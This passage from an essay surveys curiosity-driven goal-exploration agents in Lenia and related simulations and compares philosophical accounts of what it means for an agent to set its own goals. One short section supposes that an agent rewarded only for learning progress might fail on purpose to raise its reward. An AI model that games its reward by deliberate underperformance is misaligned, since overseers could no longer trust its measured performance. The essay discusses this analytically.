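Moulin-Frier and colleagues sorted the sounds into three classes for their analysis. Silent attempts have almost no voice in either window, unarticulated sounds have a voice in only one, and articulated sounds have at least some voice in both. The agent had no access to these classes. The table shows one of the nine simulations, which the researchers picked because its stages were easy to see.

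| Attempts | Silent | Unarticulated | Articulated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 30,000 | 45% | 37% | 17% |
| 30,000 to 150,000 | 4% | 89% | 7% |
| 150,000 to 240,000 | 2% | 17% | 82% |

The stages were less clear in other simulations. Seven of the nine began with a mixture of silence and unarticulated sounds, and seven had a second stage of mostly unarticulated sounds. Only four had a third stage of mostly articulated sounds. Three simulations had a fourth stage in which the agent again made mostly unarticulated sounds, perhaps because its model had lost some of what it had learned. The researchers set the boundaries between stages by eye.

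The order resembles the early vocal development of infants, who learn to use their voice before they babble in syllables. But it wasn't very surprising, because Moulin-Frier and colleagues had set out to test whether such stages would appear. Some of their design choices also favoured this order. The vocal tract starts in a resting position that makes no sound, so silence is easy. In the outcome space, silence is a single point, unarticulated sounds vary in three dimensions, and articulated sounds vary in all six, so there is more to learn about articulated sounds.

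In a second experiment, the agent could also choose to imitate one of two adult sounds. At first it made no progress by imitating and mostly pursued its own targets. After about 180,000 attempts, it began to make progress with imitation and imitated more often. Its interest faded once it could copy the adult sounds well. The experimenters did not set the time of the switch to imitation, but they did supply the adult sounds and the option of copying them.

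The model is weak evidence for any of the four kinds of surprise, because the agent learned to make the sounds its outcome space described, in roughly the order its designers had predicted.

### How the space affects which patterns turn up

Surprise matters more when discovery is the purpose of the search. Researchers have used goal exploration to look for new patterns in Lenia, a computer simulation by Bert Chan. Lenia is a smoother version of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell in its grid has a value between 0 and 1 that rises or falls depending on the values around it. The grid may go blank, fill with stripes, or produce compact shapes that look like microscopic animals and often move.

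In this setting, an attempt is one simulation. The policy parameters are the starting pattern and the settings of the update rule, and the outcome is a description of the resulting picture. The designer has to decide how to describe the picture without knowing which patterns are possible.

Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer (2019), in *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems*, tested how much the choice of goal space matters. One agent used a goal space of five hand-written measurements: the total activity, the number of active cells, their density, the pattern's asymmetry and how closely it gathers around its centre. Other agents used goal spaces that a neural network learned from pictures before or during the search. Each agent ran 5,000 simulations, the first 1,000 with random settings, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

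The agents with learned spaces found a wider variety of "animals" than the agent with hand-written measurements, but all the agents found a similar variety of other patterns. The five hand-written measurements put most animals close together, so random targets usually fell in parts of the space that described something else. The networks behind the learned spaces captured a picture's general shape better than its fine detail, which suits animals because they differ mainly in shape.

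A goal space made by an untrained network did no better than random search. The researchers measured variety with the same five hand-written features and eight learned ones, which may have favoured the agents with learned goal spaces. However, those agents also produced a larger share of animals, a result that doesn't depend on how variety was measured.

Etcheverry, who worked on that study, then led a broader comparison in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer, 2020). It gave each agent one of five goal spaces, three designed by hand and two learned beforehand. Each agent's patterns varied widely when measured in its own space but scored poorly for variety in the others.

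One of the spaces was supposed to describe textures in general, but the agent that used it produced only vertical stripes, with many different spacings. This is an unexpected route, because the agent got all the variety it needed from a single type of pattern. The surprise was also a disappointment, because the designers didn't get the textures they wanted, though they did learn that their measurements didn't capture what they meant by texture.

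### Lifeforms that emit patterns

Etcheverry and colleagues responded by letting the agent develop more goal spaces as it explored. Their program, HOLMES, starts with one neural network that learns to compress the pictures. When the network stops improving, the program divides the pictures into two groups and trains a new network on each. After 11 splits, it has a tree of 23 networks. The agent chooses a goal space at the end of one of the branches and samples a target from it.

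The researchers extended one search by 10,000 simulations and browsed the results. They found lifeforms that emerged from fluid-like structures and could emit other patterns. As far as they knew, nobody had seen such lifeforms before in two-dimensional Lenia, and Chan's original paper had left open whether they existed.

HOLMES did not measure emission, which happens over time, because it encoded only the final picture, after 200 steps. Emission is therefore another unmeasured property that people noticed. It is less direct evidence about fixed outcome spaces than the droplets are, because the goal spaces changed during the search. A single discovery also can't show that the tree of spaces was necessary to make it.

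The tree let the agent aim for differences between pictures that its first network had missed, so HOLMES comes closer than the other systems to adopting a new kind of goal. But every goal was still a compressed final picture, and the researchers had written the rule for splitting the groups. The agent could not have produced emission and then decided to aim for it.

### By-products of a simple goal

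An agent can also produce something complicated while pursuing a simple target. Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, tested this with CARL, a reinforcement-learning agent that can add or remove activity while Lenia is running. CARL's main task is to keep the grid's total activity, which they call its mass, close to a target. It draws the target, the cost of intervening and the update rule at random for each episode. At each step its reward is

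$$r = -\sqrt{\frac{|M-\tau|}{N}} - c\,a,$$

where $M$ is the current mass, $\tau$ is the target, $N$ is the number of cells and $c$ is the cost of an intervention. The value of $a$ is 1 if the agent intervenes and 0 if it does nothing.

The grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. Suppose the target mass is 125 and each intervention lowers the reward by 0.1. An agent that intervenes at every step to keep the mass at exactly 125 gets a reward of −0.1 per step. A pattern that maintains itself at a mass of 100 gives the agent about −0.078 per step without further intervention, even though it is 25 short of the target. The agent therefore has a reason to create patterns that persist on their own, which researchers call solitons.

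CARL created solitons more often than several simpler methods, including ones that added or removed mass according to the same target. The reward has no term for solitons, but they didn't surprise the designers, who had introduced the penalty for intervening partly to encourage them. The designers had also trained the agent on 85 update rules that they chose because the rules can support solitons.

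The agent's response to high mass targets is a better example of an unexpected route. It created several solitons whose masses added up to roughly the right total. Cvjetko and colleagues call this an interesting strategy but don't say whether they expected it. They also used the trained agent to map which settings of unfamiliar update rules allow solitons, and learned something about what is reachable that they had not put into the goal space. They acknowledge that the mass target "still reflects a designer's intuition about Lenia".

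Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues used an equally simple space in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024). Each goal is a pair of coordinates on the grid. Patterns in Lenia often spread everywhere or die out, so the fitness function also rewards compact ones. The researchers were looking for patterns that sense and respond to their surroundings, so finding them would be a success but not a surprise.

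Cvjetko and colleagues mention that researchers have also applied goal exploration to gene regulatory networks, through which genes affect one another's activity. Work on Flow-Lenia is more useful for studying surprise, because it moves from individual patterns to whole simulated ecosystems.

### Structures larger than the original world

The Flow-Lenia simulation keeps the total amount of matter constant, and each bit of matter carries its own rule settings, which act somewhat like genes. In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) gave an agent goals about the simulation as a whole. One experiment measured evolutionary activity, how far the result can be compressed, and how matter is distributed at different scales.

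To calculate evolutionary activity, the program checks at intervals what share of all matter carries each set of rule settings. It ignores decreases, squares each increase and sums the squares. If one set grows from 10% to 30% between two checks, the total rises by 0.2² = 0.04. If the same growth happens in four equal steps, the total rises by only 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. A target with high evolutionary activity therefore favours sudden takeovers over gradual ones.

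Goal exploration covered significantly more of the space of measurements than random search. Michel and colleagues also saw behaviour that reminded them of feeding and colonies. In a second experiment, the environment had obstacles and the goals concerned where matter ended up. Some simulations resembled the formation of new species in populations separated by barriers. These are human interpretations, and the program had no measurement for feeding or species.

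The researchers then reran a varied selection of the simulations at six grid sizes and for seven lengths of time. Some of the larger ones developed coherent structures bigger than the entire original grid. The agent could not have produced these during its search, let alone aimed for them. It found settings worth trying on a larger grid, while the researchers decided to enlarge the grid and recognised the structures.

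### Letting a person add a criterion

If people recognise most of the surprises, they may want to change the search when they see something interesting. Etcheverry and colleagues had already tested a version of HOLMES in which a simulated user scored groups of patterns, and the search then found more variety in the preferred category. In *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance*, Morel, Moulin-Frier and Barla (2025) argue that defining a behaviour space in advance "can potentially limit the global diversity of the discovered patterns". They let a person guide the search more explicitly by describing a region of interest in a separate constraint space.

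For example, a person might ask for pictures in which 60% to 70% of the cells are active. The program labels every past simulation by whether it meets this condition. It still draws targets from the ordinary goal space, but half the time it looks for the closest match only among the simulations that meet the condition, and otherwise among all of them. It then varies the settings of that match as usual. If the person changes the condition, the program only has to relabel its records and can continue the search.

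The goal space has ten general measurements of a picture. Each time the program looks for a match, it uses three of them, chosen at random, because a few of the ten might otherwise dominate the distance calculation.

Morel and colleagues tested the method on Lenia and on Gray-Scott, a simulation of two chemicals that react and spread. Gray-Scott is hard to explore at random because about 91% of random settings produce a uniform picture, compared with 19% in Lenia. They ran each method 50 times on each system, starting with 250 random simulations. The table shows the share of later simulations that met the condition of 60% to 70% active cells.

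| Method | Gray-Scott | Lenia |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random settings | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| Goal exploration, all ten measurements | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| Goal exploration, three at a time | 5.6% | 11.0% |
| Three at a time, with the region of interest | 13.7% | 19.5% |

With the region of interest, the program took an average of 3 seconds to find a suitable Gray-Scott pattern, compared with almost 23 seconds for random settings. It also found a wider variety of suitable patterns than the other methods, and its patterns overall were about as varied as those found by the same method without the region. Morel and colleagues measured variety with a separate set of texture features, so the agents couldn't score well just by filling their own goal space.

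The test shows that a person's condition can steer the search, but not that it can take the search beyond the original measurements, because the proportion of active cells was already one of the ten measurements in the goal space. In principle, a person could add a condition about something the goal space leaves out. The program would then start from suitable patterns more often but still draw its targets from the same ten measurements. Morel and colleagues point out that some preferences are hard to express as explicit conditions.

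### Which surprises have happened?

The evidence is best for unmeasured properties, and the droplet experiment is the strongest case because the researchers later tested how much the program had helped. Unexpected reach is also well documented, with examples including the limits of the four-legged robot and the rule settings that support solitons. Some examples of unexpected routes are plausible, such as the vertical stripes, but it is usually unclear exactly what the designers had expected.

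None of these studies documents an agent with a fixed outcome space adopting a new kind of goal. More experiments of the same sort would not change this, because the program draws every target from the space it already has. The droplet robot would have kept aiming for an average speed and a number of droplets, however many experiments it ran. It was the researchers who, after the third run, began to control the temperature, measure speed over time and ask why it had two peaks.

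## What would it take for an agent to set its own goals?

Whether the droplet robot set a goal, as the researchers did, or only picked targets depends on what setting a goal involves. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what has to come from the agent. It could be the selection of the goal, the motive for pursuing it, endorsement of that motive, commitment to the goal, or the goal's content.

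An agent needs more than freedom from supervision to set its own goals. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* reports that research on human-robot interaction mostly defines autonomy as the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention. By that definition, the physical tool-using robot was highly autonomous because it chose its targets for 20,000 attempts without help, but a robot that tightened the same bolt 20,000 times without help would be equally autonomous.

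### Selecting from several goals

Colas and colleagues' broad definition of "autotelic" is the easiest to meet, because it only requires the agent to select its own goals. SAGG-RIAC and AMB meet it, and so does RMB, which selects goals at random.

Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, had earlier defended a more demanding account based on selection. They asked why people readily think of a dog, or even a simple robot, as having a mind of its own, but not a chess computer. They could not appeal to the dog's free will because they assumed that dogs and computers are both deterministic. Their explanation is that the chess computer has only one top-level goal, which is to win. It can choose between attacking a bishop and protecting its king, but both are subgoals of winning. In their account, an autonomous agent has several top-level goals that it could pursue independently,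 and it chooses which to pursue next.

Covrigaru and Lindsay hold that autonomy doesn't depend on where the goals came from. In their view, a person who chooses between watching television at home and going to the movies makes an autonomous decision, even if both goals already existed. They doubt that a deterministic system could have goals that are new in a deeper sense, because every added goal either comes from outside or is a subgoal of one it already has.

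Producing goals internally does not make a system autonomous either. Covrigaru and Lindsay deny that a program would be autonomous just because it generates goals at random in a preset domain. The droplet robot nearly fits that description. AMB fits it less well because it usually chooses an object based on progress.

Covrigaru and Lindsay also expect an autonomous system to have some goals that it never finishes. A child who is asked to do the dishes is done when the sink is empty, but a maid who has to keep clean dishes in the cabinet must start again whenever they run out. They call the maid's goal homeostatic. SAGG-RIAC does not have a homeostatic goal of maintaining its skills, because although it returns to skills that are getting worse, it stops favoring them if competence settles at a low level.

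Covrigaru and Lindsay treat autonomy as a matter of degree that also depends on how an observer describes the system. They count two goals as different if different final states would satisfy them, so an AMB agent has many goals. The agent meets their central requirement if its targets for the hand, the stick and the toy are top-level goals, but not if they are all subgoals of making learning progress.

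### Having a motive of one's own

Other accounts consider why an agent selects a goal. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, treats autonomy as a relation between an agent and what it is autonomous from, such as surrounding stimuli or other agents' influence. He also distinguishes executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. For example, a courier who chooses the route but not the destination has executive autonomy.

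Castelfranchi described the distinction more fully in a comment published in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012). An agent with what he calls goal autonomy is "guided by its own internal motives". He contrasts it with an agent that carries out orders and can decide only when and how to do so. If this is right, deciding when to pursue each goal on a list isn't enough to give a robot goal autonomy.

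An AMB agent decides which outcome to aim for and when. It has goal autonomy in Castelfranchi's sense only if learning progress counts as its own motive rather than an order from its designers.

*Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) doesn't clearly settle what it would take for an agent to set its own goals. Its list of where goals come from puts motives that designers have engineered under the same heading, "inborn/given", as motives that come from evolution. That heading also includes goals that somebody imposes from outside, without any real choice by the agent.

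Castelfranchi also allows an autonomous agent to adopt someone else's goal, as long as it has its own motive for doing so. His example is Adam Smith's butcher, brewer and baker, who provide our dinner out of self-interest. Similarly, the agent with the simulated vocal tract imitated adult sounds because doing so brought it learning progress. The resemblance is only partial, because Castelfranchi requires the agent to believe that the other agent has the goal, and the vocal agent had no beliefs about adults.

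In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) use a different argument to arrive at motives. They use the word "agent" for anything that serves a goal. A cup is an agent while it serves someone's goal of storing coffee. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own goals. Luck and d'Inverno call these agents autonomous.

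An agent that sets its own goals generates them from motivations. Luck and d'Inverno define a motivation as any desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate and adopt goals, and that affects how it pursues them. Unlike a goal, a motivation is not a state of affairs to bring about. Greed, for instance, doesn't specify one, though it may lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank.

Luck and d'Inverno's main example is a robot that fits tyres on a production line. It has three motivations: achievement, which its designers define in terms of fitting tyres; hunger, which concerns its power supply; and self-preservation, which concerns avoiding breakdowns. Normally the robot generates goals of attaching tyres to cars. If its power runs low, it may generate the goal of recharging instead, and if it is about to overheat, it can generate the goal of pausing. They consider the robot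 autonomous because it generates its goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them.

SAGG-RIAC fits this account well. A preference for learning progress doesn't specify where the hand should end up, but it leads the program to generate goals that do. Luck and d'Inverno left open exactly how motivations generate goals, and the formula for interest is one explicit way to do so. If that preference counts as a motivation, SAGG-RIAC and AMB are both autonomous agents by Luck and d'Inverno's definition. The case for RMB is weaker, because it has no preference for one target over another.

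In *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, Huber objects that Luck and d'Inverno don't require an agent's motivations to come from inside the agent. An outside force could completely dominate those motivations, and the agent would still count as autonomous. Huber makes the same objection to Covrigaru and Lindsay, and finds both results contrary to the idea of autonomy.

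Huber instead counts the layers of reasoning and representation that separate outside influences from the agent's goals. With no layers, outsiders control the goals directly. With more layers, the agent has more opportunities to examine an influence and reject it. The count is a reasonable measure of how easily someone can interfere with a running agent, but it doesn't account for the designer's influence. Huber's example program, JAM, reads its first goals from a text file when it starts. The designers of an AMB agent also influence it before it starts, and after that nobody tells it which target to choose. Huber's measure therefore doesn't settle whether an AMB agent sets a goal when it chooses a target.

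Pim Haselager gave a different answer in *Robotics, Philosophy and the Problems of Autonomy* (2005). He thought a robot could own some of its goals, depending on whether they arise from an "ongoing attempt, sustained by both the body and the control system," to maintain homeostasis, or a stable internal condition. *Autonomy* (2007), a blog post that summarises his argument, describes the usual philosophical objection that robots do not choose their goals because programmers and designers supply all of them.

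A robot that regulates its own energy is in some sense pursuing a goal of its own, even though it isn't free to ignore that goal, because its success or failure depends on it. Haselager therefore doesn't require the choice that is central for Covrigaru and Lindsay. He also thought that evolutionary robotics, in which behaviour develops through variation and selection, could increase a robot's autonomy by letting the programmer step back from designing that behaviour.

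The tyre robot's goal of recharging would probably meet Haselager's requirement, but its goal of fitting tyres would not. SAGG-RIAC and AMB do not meet it either. If the simulated arm misses every target for the rest of the run, it will score poorly, but it will be no more likely to break down than an arm that hits them all.

### Making an end one's own

Immanuel Kant holds that setting an end takes more than having a motive. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argues that other people can force someone to act in ways that serve an end, but can't force them to have it as their own. For example, a guard can make a prisoner dig a ditch, but only the prisoner can adopt the ditch as an end.

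Kant's idea of setting an end differs from his better-known idea of autonomy, which concerns the principles on which a person acts. *Between heteronomy and autonomy. The presage of intention*, an essay on autonomy in morality, quotes his description of the will as "being law to itself" and so independent of anything external. Setting an end is more ordinary. A person does it when deciding to learn the piano, for example, but it still requires a free choice by a rational being. A goal exploration agent doesn't set ends in this sense, because its selection rule and random draws determine its target, and it has no reasons for the target that it could consider and reject.

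Christine Korsgaard, a leading interpreter of Kant, holds that choosing an end involves regarding it as worth pursuing. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that self-conscious beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she extends agency to other animals, but argues that instincts determine what an animal acts for, whereas people can choose the principles they act on.

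At most, then, a goal exploration agent would resemble Korsgaard's animals, with its rule for selecting goals in place of instinct. SAGG-RIAC can compare how interesting regions are, but it can't evaluate whether interest is a good reason to choose goals there.

Harry Frankfurt also focused on endorsement, but he described it in terms of desires about desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he discusses a drug addict who wants to take the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. If the addict takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he didn't want to act on. Frankfurt contrasts this person with what he calls a wanton, who doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. A wanton may still reason carefully about how to get what it wants.

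SAGG-RIAC's higher level compares changes in competence to select goals for the lower level to pursue. In Frankfurt's hierarchy, by contrast, the higher level consists of preferences about which desires should move the agent to act. SAGG-RIAC has no preference about whether learning progress should determine its choices. SAGG-RIAC and AMB are therefore, at best, what Frankfurt calls wantons, agents that have desires but no preferences about which of them they act on.

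Some philosophers also ask whether the agent could change its final goal. Totschnig (2019) argues that an agent with a predetermined and unchangeable goal isn't autonomous in the philosophical sense, however freely it pursues that goal. Totschnig thinks an artificial agent could in principle be autonomous in this sense. The predominant view is that it couldn't, because changing its final goal would work against that goal and so would never be rational. An AMB agent changes its target with every attempt but can't change the rule that makes progress valuable. If making progress is its final goal, the agent isn't autonomous in Totschnig's sense.

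### Committing to a goal

The psychological definition that the developers borrowed from Elliot and Fryer requires only that the agent represent a future object and be committed to approaching or avoiding it. According to Colas and colleagues, this means that goal-directed behaviour is proactive and not just a reaction. They treat the learning agent as the organism and future reward as the object it approaches. If one accepts this translation, SAGG-RIAC and AMB clearly have goals, since each represents its target before acting and the target affects what it does. But Elliot and Fryer were defining what it is to have a goal. If an engineer typed in (30, 0) as a target for the ball, the robot would represent it and act on it in the same way, so meeting the definition doesn't show that the robot set the goal itself.

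Michael Bratman has a more demanding idea of commitment. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that intentions differ from desires because they settle what to do. Suppose someone intends to fly to Lisbon on Friday. She no longer weighs the trip against other ways to spend the day, unless something important changes. She works out how to get to the airport, and she turns down a lunch invitation for that day because she can't do both. If she had only wanted to go, she could have gone on wanting the lunch just as much.

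The simulated arm in SAGG-RIAC commits to its goals to a small degree. It keeps its target throughout an attempt and sets subgoals on the way there. But it doesn't compare the target with others during an attempt, so it never has to keep the target despite a reason to switch. The designers also wrote the rules for when it gives up.

AMB involves less commitment. It normally drops a target after one attempt, whether or not it succeeded, and its targets never have to be compatible. The two-dimensional simulation resets after each attempt, so moving a stick to the left now can't interfere with moving it to the right later. A goal exploration agent is therefore committed in Bratman's sense only within one attempt, if at all.

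Bratman's theory inspired a family of programs called belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Huber describes an intention in such a program as a representation of the agent's commitment to a particular plan. JAM, one such program, sorts its intentions by their current usefulness on every cycle, so a component called an intention may be less stable than the intentions Bratman had in mind. Adding an intention component to AMB would matter only if it changed how the agent kept or gave up its goals.

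### Supplying the content

An agent could select a goal, care about it and stick to it even if someone else had defined all the possible goals. The fuller definition of "autotelic" from Colas and colleagues excludes such an agent, at least on a strict reading, because it also requires the agent to represent and generate its goals. SAGG-RIAC and AMB learn only which goals to sample more often, so they don't meet that definition.

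Representing goals matters because an agent's goal normally affects what it needs to notice. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) compares crossing a busy road with hailing a taxi. A person who wants to cross needs to know where the crossing is and whether the signal has changed, while the same person hailing a taxi needs to know which approaching vehicles are taxis and whether they are free.

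A goal can be defined as a preference ordering over distributions of experience, meaning that it ranks ways of behaving by the kinds of experience they are likely to produce. If two ways of behaving are equally good for the goal, the agent can treat them as the same. For example, a person who only wants to get to the park can ignore the differences between routes. If the person also wants coffee, the routes that pass a café become a separate category.

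In a standard reinforcement-learning system, the designer specifies both the description of the world and the reward in advance. Amir and colleagues propose that in people and other animals, both develop from the goal. Goal exploration with a fixed outcome space reverses this order, because the designer first decides which differences to record and the agent then makes its goals from them.

AMB has some flexibility within those limits. When the agent switches its aim from the stick to the toy, the stick's final position no longer affects its score. The agent has in effect chosen which of the recorded differences matter for now. But it can't set a goal involving the stick's angle, or anything else the program doesn't record.

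### The requirements side by side

The table lists each account's main requirement. "Partly" and "depends" mark answers that vary with how one interprets the program.

| Account | What must come from the agent | Do SAGG-RIAC and AMB supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Colas and colleagues, broad definition | Selection | Yes |
| Covrigaru and Lindsay | Selection among several top-level goals | Depends on whether targets are top-level goals |
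| Castelfranchi | Motive | Depends on whether learning progress is the agent's own motive |
| Luck and d'Inverno | Motive that generates goals | Yes, if a preference for progress is a motivation |
| Haselager | Motive rooted in keeping itself going | No |
| Kant and Korsgaard | Endorsement of an end as worth pursuing | No |
| Frankfurt | Endorsement of the desires that move it | No |
| Elliot and Fryer | Commitment to a represented goal, whoever chose it | Yes, as the developers read it |
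| Bratman | Commitment that resists reconsideration | Partly, within one attempt |
| Colas and colleagues, fuller definition | Selection and content | Partly, because designers supply most of the content |

### How much of the dispute is about words?

Some of these accounts define different things. Elliot and Fryer define a goal, Bratman defines intention, and Covrigaru and Lindsay explain what makes a system autonomous. They seem to conflict about AMB only if we assume that each is a theory of "setting a goal".

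Describing a case without the disputed word can show how much of a dispute is verbal. Suppose Ana says an AMB robot sets its own goals and Ben says it doesn't. Ana may mean that the robot selected the joystick and the target position, while Ben may mean that it didn't decide whether moving joysticks was worthwhile. Both can be right, and without the word "set" they may no longer disagree.

The developers' language makes this kind of misunderstanding easy. Colas and colleagues write that in standard multi-goal learning, where engineers define the goals and reward functions in advance, "the experimenter sets goals to the agent". Engineers also defined the possible goals and the fitness functions for AMB. The engineers therefore set AMB's goals if setting goals means defining the possibilities, but the agent sets them if it means selecting one of those possibilities.

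Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same vocabulary. Ana and Ben could agree to use "goal" only for top-level goals and still disagree about whether the hand, the stick and the toy are more like means to learning progress, as two roads are means of reaching the same town, or more like destinations. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a person needs an adequate range of options to be autonomous, and two people who agree about what selection is could still disagree about whether a range chosen by an engineer is adequate.

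People also disagree about what makes a motive one's own. A motive can be someone's own even if it came from elsewhere, since people don't choose to be hungry or curious. Anyone who rejects learning progress as the robot's own motive because an engineer installed it has to explain why inherited hunger is different.

Haselager and Frankfurt give competing explanations of the difference between acting for oneself and carrying out an order. In the case of hunger, Haselager points to its role in keeping the body going, while Frankfurt points to a person's ability to take a stand on whether hunger should move them. A robot that recharges itself but can't reflect has a goal of its own by Haselager's account, but Frankfurt would call it a wanton because it takes no stand on what moves it. A stamp collector who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by a love of stamps easily meets Frankfurt's condition,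 but it is much harder to trace the hobby to keeping the body stable, as Haselager's account requires.

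## Is selecting a target by learning progress a choice of goal, or a step in one fixed task?

Someone can accept everything so far about how AMB and SAGG-RIAC work and still deny that they set goals. On this view, each agent has had the same objective since its designers switched it on, and its targets are only ways of pursuing it.

### The deflationary argument

For an AMB agent, the argument has four steps:

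1. The agent has one standing objective, which is to make learning progress.
2. It selects targets for an object because practice with that object has been producing progress, so each target is a means to the objective.
3. Selecting a means to a fixed objective is choosing an action, as when a chess computer chooses a move in order to win.
4. When the agent selects a target, it therefore chooses an action and doesn't set a goal.

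Forestier and colleagues lend some support to the first step, because they describe progress as a reward that "the agent will seek to maximize" when it decides which objects to explore. The argument doesn't apply to RMB, which selects at random and has no such objective.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, provides formal support for the argument, although his aim is to explain how people and machines could create new objectives. He starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning, which specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. His model adds a higher-level MDP in which the agent's actions are choices of goals, and the chosen goal determines the rewards at the lower level. He notes that one can rewrite any such problem as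 a single "flat" MDP with a larger state space.

Suppose a robot can aim a ball at a left or a right target. It last missed the left target by 20 cm and the right one by 12 cm. At the higher level, the robot selects a target and earns a reward equal to its improvement since it last tried that target. At the lower level, it chooses a push and is scored on how close the ball gets to the selected target.

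A programmer can flatten the problem by adding a memory slot to the state. When the slot is empty, the robot can only write "left" or "right" in it. When the slot is full, the robot can only choose a push, which empties the slot.

| Slot | Last misses (left, right) | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Empty | 20 cm, 12 cm | Write "left" | 0 |
| Left | 20 cm, 12 cm | Push; the ball stops 12 cm away | 8 |
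| Empty | 12 cm, 12 cm | Write "right" | 0 |
| Right | 12 cm, 12 cm | Push; the ball stops 11 cm away | 1 |

The robot makes the same pushes and the same 9 cm of progress in both versions. But in the flat version, selecting a target is just another action, like pushing the ball.

### What the rewriting leaves out

The table doesn't show how the robot decides which push to make. If progress were its only reward for that choice too, it might learn to fail on purpose. SAGG-RIAC counts a fall in competence as much as a rise, so deliberate failures could increase a region's interest. Three deliberate failures followed by three perfect hits would give the region an interest of 0.5, twice that of the improving region in the earlier example.

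SAGG-RIAC robots don't do this, because their movement controller chooses movements to reach the target, without using learning progress. A flat version that behaved the same way would still have to use the target in the slot to decide which pushes were good.

AMB gives less reason to fail on purpose, since a deliberate failure reduces progress by as much as the recovery increases it. But its movements also depend on the target and not on progress, which guides the selection of targets. The first step of the argument is therefore too simple.

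The rewriting also works in the other direction. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, showed that one can describe any continuous reward function, to any desired accuracy, as if it came from a goal:

$$r(c,a) = -\lVert h(c) - f(a)\rVert^2 + e_c(c) + e_a(a)$$

Here $c$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, $h(c)$ is the goal in that situation and $f(a)$ is the outcome of the action. The last two terms depend only on the situation or only on the action. Suppose the reward is $2ca$, where $c$ and $a$ are single numbers. This formula doesn't mention a target, but

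$$2ca = -(c-a)^2 + c^2 + a^2,$$

so one can treat $c$ as a goal and $a$ as an outcome that should match it.

Rolf and Asada tried the method on records of about 1.6 million visits to Yahoo's front page. The situation was what Yahoo knew about the visitor, the action was the choice of a news story to feature, and the reward was a click. The method converted each visitor's data into a "goal", a point in a space with a few dimensions. They estimated that, with five dimensions, the method would get more than 2.25 times as many clicks as choosing stories at random. It would be odd to say that the website set itself a goal for every visitor.

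The fact that we can describe a system with or without goals therefore doesn't settle whether it has any. If a description without goals were enough to show that a system sets none, it would also show that people set none, at least if people can be modeled as decision processes. This is because the model's state could include their motives and memories too.

Rolf and Asada also deny that improvement is a goal in the narrow sense, because it doesn't specify a value to reach and an agent can never finish achieving it. By this definition, an AMB agent's targets are its only goals. But this only slightly weakens the deflationary argument, because a sceptic can call progress a drive instead of a goal without changing the other steps.

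### An objective that depends on the agent

Gershman keeps the two levels mainly for a practical reason. Once the agent has fixed a goal, it can work out how to act in a much smaller state space than in the flat version. He also argues that the two-level description is psychologically plausible, but neither point shows that the agent sets goals.

Another feature of Gershman's model offers a better reply to the deflationary argument. The higher-level objective depends on the agent's own state, and he calls this kind of objective a subjective function. Two agents in the same situation can therefore get different scores, whereas an ordinary objective, such as winning at chess, scores every agent in the same way.

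The subjective function he studies is expected prediction error, which favours goals that will turn out better than the agent expects. At each moment, the prediction error is

$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma \hat V_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_g(s_t),$$

where $R_g$ is the reward under goal $g$, $\hat V_g$ is the agent's estimate of future reward and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the agent adds up these errors with the same discount, every estimate except the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels out. As long as the estimates don't change in the meantime, what remains on average is

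$$U_g = V_g - \hat V_g,$$

the true value of pursuing the goal minus the agent's estimate of it.

Suppose a robot would hit the left target 80% of the time and expects to hit it 80% of the time. It would hit the right target 50% of the time but expects only 20%. An agent maximizing hits would choose the left target. Gershman's agent would choose the right one, which scores 0.3, while the left scores 0. A second robot with the same abilities might expect 40% on the left and 50% on the right, and it would choose the left target. Predicting either robot's choice therefore requires knowing what it expected.

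In practice, the robot would have to predict how far its own estimates were off, and Gershman acknowledges that he has not yet fully worked out the framework as a practical algorithm. But learning progress depends on the agent in the same way. Two AMB agents with the same body and the same rule can prefer different objects because their past successes differ.

The flat version's larger state can include what the agent expects, so this dependence doesn't block the rewriting. It does show that the designer hasn't decided which target the agent will pursue, but not that the agent has set a goal, because the designer did decide how the agent's state determines its target. A robot vacuum cleaner also acts on its own state when it returns to its dock because its battery is low. Someone also has to choose the subjective function. Gershman's criteria for a good one include that it should lead the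 agent to cover many goals and be hard to game by self-deception, but his agents don't help choose those criteria.

### Targets that define success

While a target is active, it determines what counts as success. Gershman uses this to distinguish choosing a goal from choosing an option, which in reinforcement learning is an extended action such as going to a particular patch to forage. An animal that switches patches still wants food, so its reward function stays the same. In Gershman's model, a new goal brings a new reward function. He compares this to deciding to have a baby, which can change what a person finds rewarding.

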